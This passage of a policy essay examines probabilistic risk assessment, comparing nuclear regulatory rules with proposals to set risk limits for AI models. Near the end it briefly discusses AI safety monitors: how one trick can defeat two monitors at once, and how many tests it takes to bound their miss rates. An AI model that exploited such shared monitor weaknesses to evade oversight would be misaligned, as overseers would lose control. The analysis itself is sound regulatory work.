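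The estimates without AI came from reports on past attacks, with an expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts used two benchmarks, one with 40 hacking puzzles and the other with 40 real software flaws. They chose tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, asked experts how every factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that level. This is the weakest step because no data directly link a benchmark score to the number or success of real attacks.

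The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

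A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible damage.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the declines partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges in those experts' estimates. For example, an attack without AI might have a 90 percent chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 10 percent chance of causing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates the damage with AI at $1.2 million and leaves out the rare disaster, the average falls by more than half even though the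 typical attack does more damage.

In a direct comparison on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if all three were 70 percent too low, the estimate of total damage would be about 37 times too low. In practice, the two groups' estimates of the increase sometimes differed more than tenfold. The humans' estimates were also so lopsided that a regulator who set a limit using the average increase would be planning for an outcome worse than at least three quarters of those the computer produced.

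Murray and colleagues do "not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time", but they hope that models like theirs will help policymakers set risk thresholds. These positions are compatible because the first is about the study's estimates and the second is about its method. The disclaimer also doesn't rule out comparing scenarios, for example to decide which attacks defenders should prepare for first. But comparing the ransomware scenario with the others would be misleading if its estimates came from people and the others were simulated.

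A regulator also cannot correct the numbers by assuming that they are too high or too low. The simulated experts may have underestimated the damage, but the analysts left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get around an AI developer's safeguards, and both choices push the estimates up. Harold Lewis's group likewise could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimates were too high or too low.

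The disclaimer applies only "at this time," but nobody has set a date for it to end. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), already describes a much stronger use. It outlines a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a limit before allowing release. That would be principal-basis use. Like Rasmussen's team, Touzet and colleagues leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

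In July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice called for companies to model systemic risks. Five months later, Murray and colleagues published risk estimates using this method and advised against relying on them. Companies that follow the Code must therefore use risk modeling, even though some of the method's leading developers do not yet consider its results exact enough for decisions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because AI lacks the failure records that engineers have for pumps and valves. This would discourage false precision, but it would not have resolved the ransomware disagreement, since estimates more than ten times apart would still fall in different bands.

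Bands also don't help with dangers that nobody has listed. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts cannot yet describe every possible AI catastrophe, so they cannot assign a probability to each. The researchers want separate teams to invent detailed scenarios and insurers to estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism, when the government asks them to estimate their losses from events such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus in the field. Murray and colleagues concede that their nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. A regulator who set a limit on total expected harm would have to decide how much of that limit to reserve for attacks that no one had modelled.

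## Rules on use that go further than a disclaimer

Murray and colleagues could advise regulators not to use their exact numbers, but could not enforce that advice. A regulator can go further by setting rules for what a risk study must contain before anyone relies on it, and for what a decision needs besides the study. The NRC has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. It announced the first edition of its main guide on the subject in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), 23 years after the Reactor Safety Study.

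### Five conditions for changing a plant

The owner of a nuclear plant must follow its licensing basis, which includes the regulations, technical specifications and commitments that apply to that plant. Owners often want to change it, for example to test some valves less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how they can support such a request with a PRA. In the current edition, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a change has to meet five principles:

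1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

The PRA's figures mainly address the fourth principle, so a low risk estimate cannot make up for a thin safety margin. The guide is stricter than a disclaimer against using a study as the sole basis for a decision, because it names the other conditions and puts the burden of proof on the owner.

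The numerical limits depend on how much the change would raise the core damage frequency:

| Increase per reactor per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁶ | considers the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | considers the change only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| above 10⁻⁵ | does not normally consider the change |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and the owner has to meet both sets. Many small changes could still add up, so the NRC expects owners and staff to track their cumulative effect. The safety problems that staff once compared one at a time with the Reactor Safety Study's total could add up in the same way. Owners who combine several changes in one request also should not use a lower risk from rare accidents, such as those caused by earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from fairly likely ones.

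The guide is not legally binding, and the NRC calls the boundaries between its numerical regions "indicative values only". An owner may use another method if it gives the agency enough grounds to approve the change. The guide has force mostly because, under the licence, owners can't make some changes without the NRC's approval.

### Changes that pass and fail

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which rises to 10⁻⁴ per year whenever one of its two emergency generators is out of service. The difference is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the owner wants five more days a year for generator repairs, the increase applies for only those five days, so the annual increase is 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 5/365, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The table compares this with two other invented proposals:

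| Proposal | Increase per year | New total per year | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| five more repair days a year | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | passes |
| permanently remove one generator | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | fails |
| have operators start a pump that now starts automatically | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | passes |

The longer repairs would probably get approval if the owner also showed that the plant kept enough protection and margin during them. The guide allows temporary periods with one of several redundant systems out of service. Permanently removing the generator would fail the numerical test by a factor of six and also eliminate a layer of redundancy.

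The NRC could still reject the pump proposal, even though it has the smallest increase. The NRC prefers engineered systems to procedures, and the owner would have to show that the plant did not rely too heavily on its operators. There is good reason to look beyond the size of the increase, which depends on an estimate of how often people under stress will forget a step or take too long. The guide lists human performance as a subject on which experts disagree about the right model.

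### Uncertainty and the quality of the model

Owners also need to show how far they can trust their figures. The NRC's 2009 report *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855) divides uncertainty from limited knowledge into three types.

Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as failure rates. Analysts give each input a range of possible values with a probability for each, then calculate the mean result. They must take care when several components share the same uncertain rate. Suppose two identical pumps share a failure rate that, given the data, is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 19 in 1,000. The average rate is 1 in 100, and squaring it gives a 10⁻⁴ chance that both pumps fail. But because both pumps have the same rate, the correct figure is the average of 0.001² and 0.019², which is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Squaring the average gives little more than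 half the correct figure, even if one pump's failure never causes the other's.

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something. The owner then repeats the calculation with reasonable alternatives. If another plausible model puts the core damage frequency at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year while a generator is out, the five extra repair days add about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁷. The change could still pass because the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴, but the owner now has to demonstrate that total.

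Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model leaves out. The owner can calculate an upper bound on the risk from a known omission, such as accidents during shutdown, or show that the change does not affect it, but nobody can do this for a danger no one has thought of. NRC staff wrote in 2011 that they typically address such dangers through defence in depth. A better PRA therefore can't replace the second principle, which protects against accidents missing from the PRA.

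The NRC also sets expectations for the PRA itself. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, it endorses a standard from two engineering societies that grades each part of a model by its detail, realism and fit to the plant. The middle grade is enough for most uses. The model has to represent the plant as it is built and run, which would be an obstacle to using the Level 3 PRA's 2012 model to decide a request today.

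The NRC asks for more from a PRA when a decision depends more heavily on it. This is the largest practical difference from a disclaimer like Samuel Chilk's 1979 instruction, which barred using one study's probabilities as the principal basis for a decision, however careful the user was. Under the newer rules, an owner can give a PRA more weight by doing more work to justify it.

### Whether the NRC follows the rules

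The consulting firm Scientech carried out the review for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006). It concluded that the agency was using PRA appropriately in the areas it examined, but found two problems with record-keeping and software.

The first concerned the NRC's own models of individual plants, which staff use to judge inspection findings and check owners' requests. Some regional offices were using newer versions that the agency had not fully documented. Staff might therefore get a different answer than they had a year earlier and be unable to trace which assumption had changed. Scientech also could not fully determine the quality requirements for the software that ran the models. NRC officials agreed with both findings.

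This is moderately good evidence that staff followed accepted methods, but Scientech did not assess whether the NRC's efforts to expand the use of PRA were effective. Its summary also omits how often staff rejected a change that met the numerical limits but weakened defence in depth. That figure would be a better test of whether the five principles constrain anyone.

The NRC may soon do less of this checking itself. Owners can already make some changes without prior approval if those changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting owners use PRA results to show that a change meets this condition. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the wider proposal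 removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the proposed limit as an increase in core damage frequency of less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, half the boundary for very small changes in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Owners would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The committee supported the approach, noting that risk assessments had matured and that decades of peer review had helped address concerns about their quality. But it found little guidance on how owners should judge defence in depth and margins, which NRC staff now check when owners request licence changes.

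The pump proposal in the example adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the proposed limit. An owner might be able to approve it alone by documenting why defence in depth was still adequate. The committee recommended that NRC staff concentrate on these judgements in their early audits and inspections. Without such checks, the risk figure would be the only condition with a firm test, and it could in practice become the principal basis for the decision.

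### Separating the assessment from the decision

Another way to control the use of risk studies is to separate the people or steps that estimate a risk from those that decide what to do about it. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, proposed a version of this in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report defined risk assessment as the use of evidence to estimate harm to health, and risk management as the choice of a response in light of costs, politics and technical options. Rasmussen's team had divided the work similarly when it estimated reactor risk and left society to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

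The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct in concept from regulatory decisions, so that officials could not quietly adjust an estimate to fit the regulation they preferred. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, partly because assessors need to know which questions the regulator has to answer. It also recommended written assessments, outside review and common guidelines for handling gaps in the evidence.

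Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objected that the boundary between science and policy is itself negotiated. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she argued that calling a question scientific gives experts authority over it, so agencies, companies and campaigners have reasons to draw the line in different places. The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that values also affect how scientists describe evidence. She pointed to dioxin experiments in which different groups of pathologists examined slides from the same rats and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer could lead to unnecessary regulation, while not counting them could mean missing a danger.

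Estimates of risk at low doses show the problem. Suppose that 10 percent of rats develop tumours at a dose 10,000 times what people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, people have an extra risk of one in 100,000. If there is a safe threshold somewhere between the two doses, the extra risk may be zero. Testing which is right would take hundreds of thousands of animals. An assessor still has to choose a model, and the choice depends partly on whether it is worse to regulate a harmless chemical or to permit a harmful one.

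One reply is that scientists can report probabilities and let officials choose. This helps when the uncertainty is already in the model, but the assessor must still decide which models to include and how much weight to give each. A stronger reply is that the 1983 committee acknowledged that assessors make policy judgements when evidence is insufficient, and never claimed that assessment was free of values. It wanted agencies to settle those judgements in public guidelines before anyone knew which company would benefit.

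In Regulatory Guide 1.174, for example, the NRC tells plant owners to start with the mean of a risk estimate, which gives more weight than the median to the chance of a very high value. The choice of statistic can affect the outcome. Suppose an analysis of a plant change gives a risk increase with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and a 5 percent chance of being more than ten times higher. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the median is below the boundary of 10⁻⁶ and the mean is above it. Using the mean is partly a value judgement, but the rule is public and applies to every owner.

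Jasanoff is right that no procedure can remove values from an assessment. Separating assessment from policy is still useful if it makes people state their value judgements where others can challenge them. It becomes misleading when an agency presents an estimate as pure science and treats only the safety standard as open to debate.

### Proposals for binding rules on AI

Several proposals for AI resemble the reactor rules. Touzet and colleagues, for example, outline a system of audited risk models and preset risk tolerances. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with some deterministic requirements. They want AI regulation to do the same.

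An auditor would need to see much more than the final number. Suppose a developer uses two monitoring systems that each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and reports that 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the same trick works on both systems, the true figure may be nearly 1 in 100. To find the error, the auditor would need results from tests that used the same attacks on both systems. Touzet and colleagues ask developers to account for such dependencies, as nuclear analysts do for common-cause failures.

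The results would also need an expiry date. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. If progress became twice as fast, developers would use up that allowance in about six months. A rule could therefore make an assessment expire on a fixed date or when the model gains abilities the assessment doesn't cover, whichever comes first. The second condition matters more when progress is unpredictable, but it works only if someone keeps testing the model after release.

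Regulators could also limit each safety case's approval to one deployment. Ziosi and colleagues note that the abilities of frontier AI systems depend on prompts, connected tools and interactions with other systems. A model that is safe enough as a chatbot might not be safe enough when it controls a company's computers. Under this rule, a developer couldn't reuse the chatbot's safety case for the second use. However, a popular model may have thousands of uses, and a regulator couldn't review a separate case for each. It would probably have to define broad classes, such as systems that can run code without human approval, and require a new case when a model moves from one class to another.

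Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should use risk models as evidence, not replace them. A risk model maps the ways a system could cause harm and estimates how likely each one is. A developer that wrote only a safety case could more easily overlook a danger that didn't fit the case's argument.

### What the reactor rules had that AI lacks

The NRC's numerical limits depend on records of component failures, which AI developers mostly don't have. According to Touzet and colleagues, current AI models are not built from separate parts that people designed and can interpret individually. Analysts therefore can't break a model's dangerous behaviour into component failures in the same way.

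Testers can still count failures in some of the safeguards around the model. If a monitoring system catches all of 3,000 independent test attacks, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks of that kind. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10 million the same way would take about 30 million tests. Even then, real attackers could look for methods that the testers hadn't tried, a problem that doesn't arise with mechanical failures such as a pump breaking down.

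Reactors also change slowly. A plant runs for decades, so its owner can update the PRA after each change and compare the predictions with operating experience. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone has collected much evidence about it. Data from the old model may still help, but someone has to show that the new model behaves similarly in the relevant respects.

AI also lacks an established set of deterministic requirements. Regulatory Guide 1.174 mostly concerns small changes to plants that already meet detailed engineering rules, so a plant would still have other protection if its PRA were flawed. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of current AI models makes strong safety guarantees difficult, and recommend research into systems that developers can prove are safe. Until such systems exist, a regulator that adopted risk tolerances would rely more heavily on probability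 estimates than the NRC does, and would have worse data.

They propose handling sparse data and rapid change by continually updating the models with test results, incidents and attempts to defeat the safeguards. They also want more disciplined use of expert judgement, including checks on how accurate the experts' estimates have been. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that risk modelling must wait for complete data. For example, the Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and human errors as important before Three Mile Island, even though its overall probabilities were unreliable.

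The reply is weaker as a defence of numerical limits. Updating can correct an estimate only if relevant evidence arrives before the harm, and AI catastrophes can be counted only after they happen. Nuclear engineers also had decades to agree on methods. The first edition of their PRA standard dates from 2002, 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study. Frontier AI has no comparable consensus yet.

Regulators could require the proposed audits, expiry dates and limits on deployment now, before setting a numerical risk tolerance, because only the tolerance requires an accurate probability of catastrophe. Suppose regulators set a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year before anyone can estimate the risk to within a factor of 100. A developer could then choose defensible assumptions that give 10⁻⁶ even if the true risk is 10⁻⁴, and an auditor would have little basis for rejecting the result.
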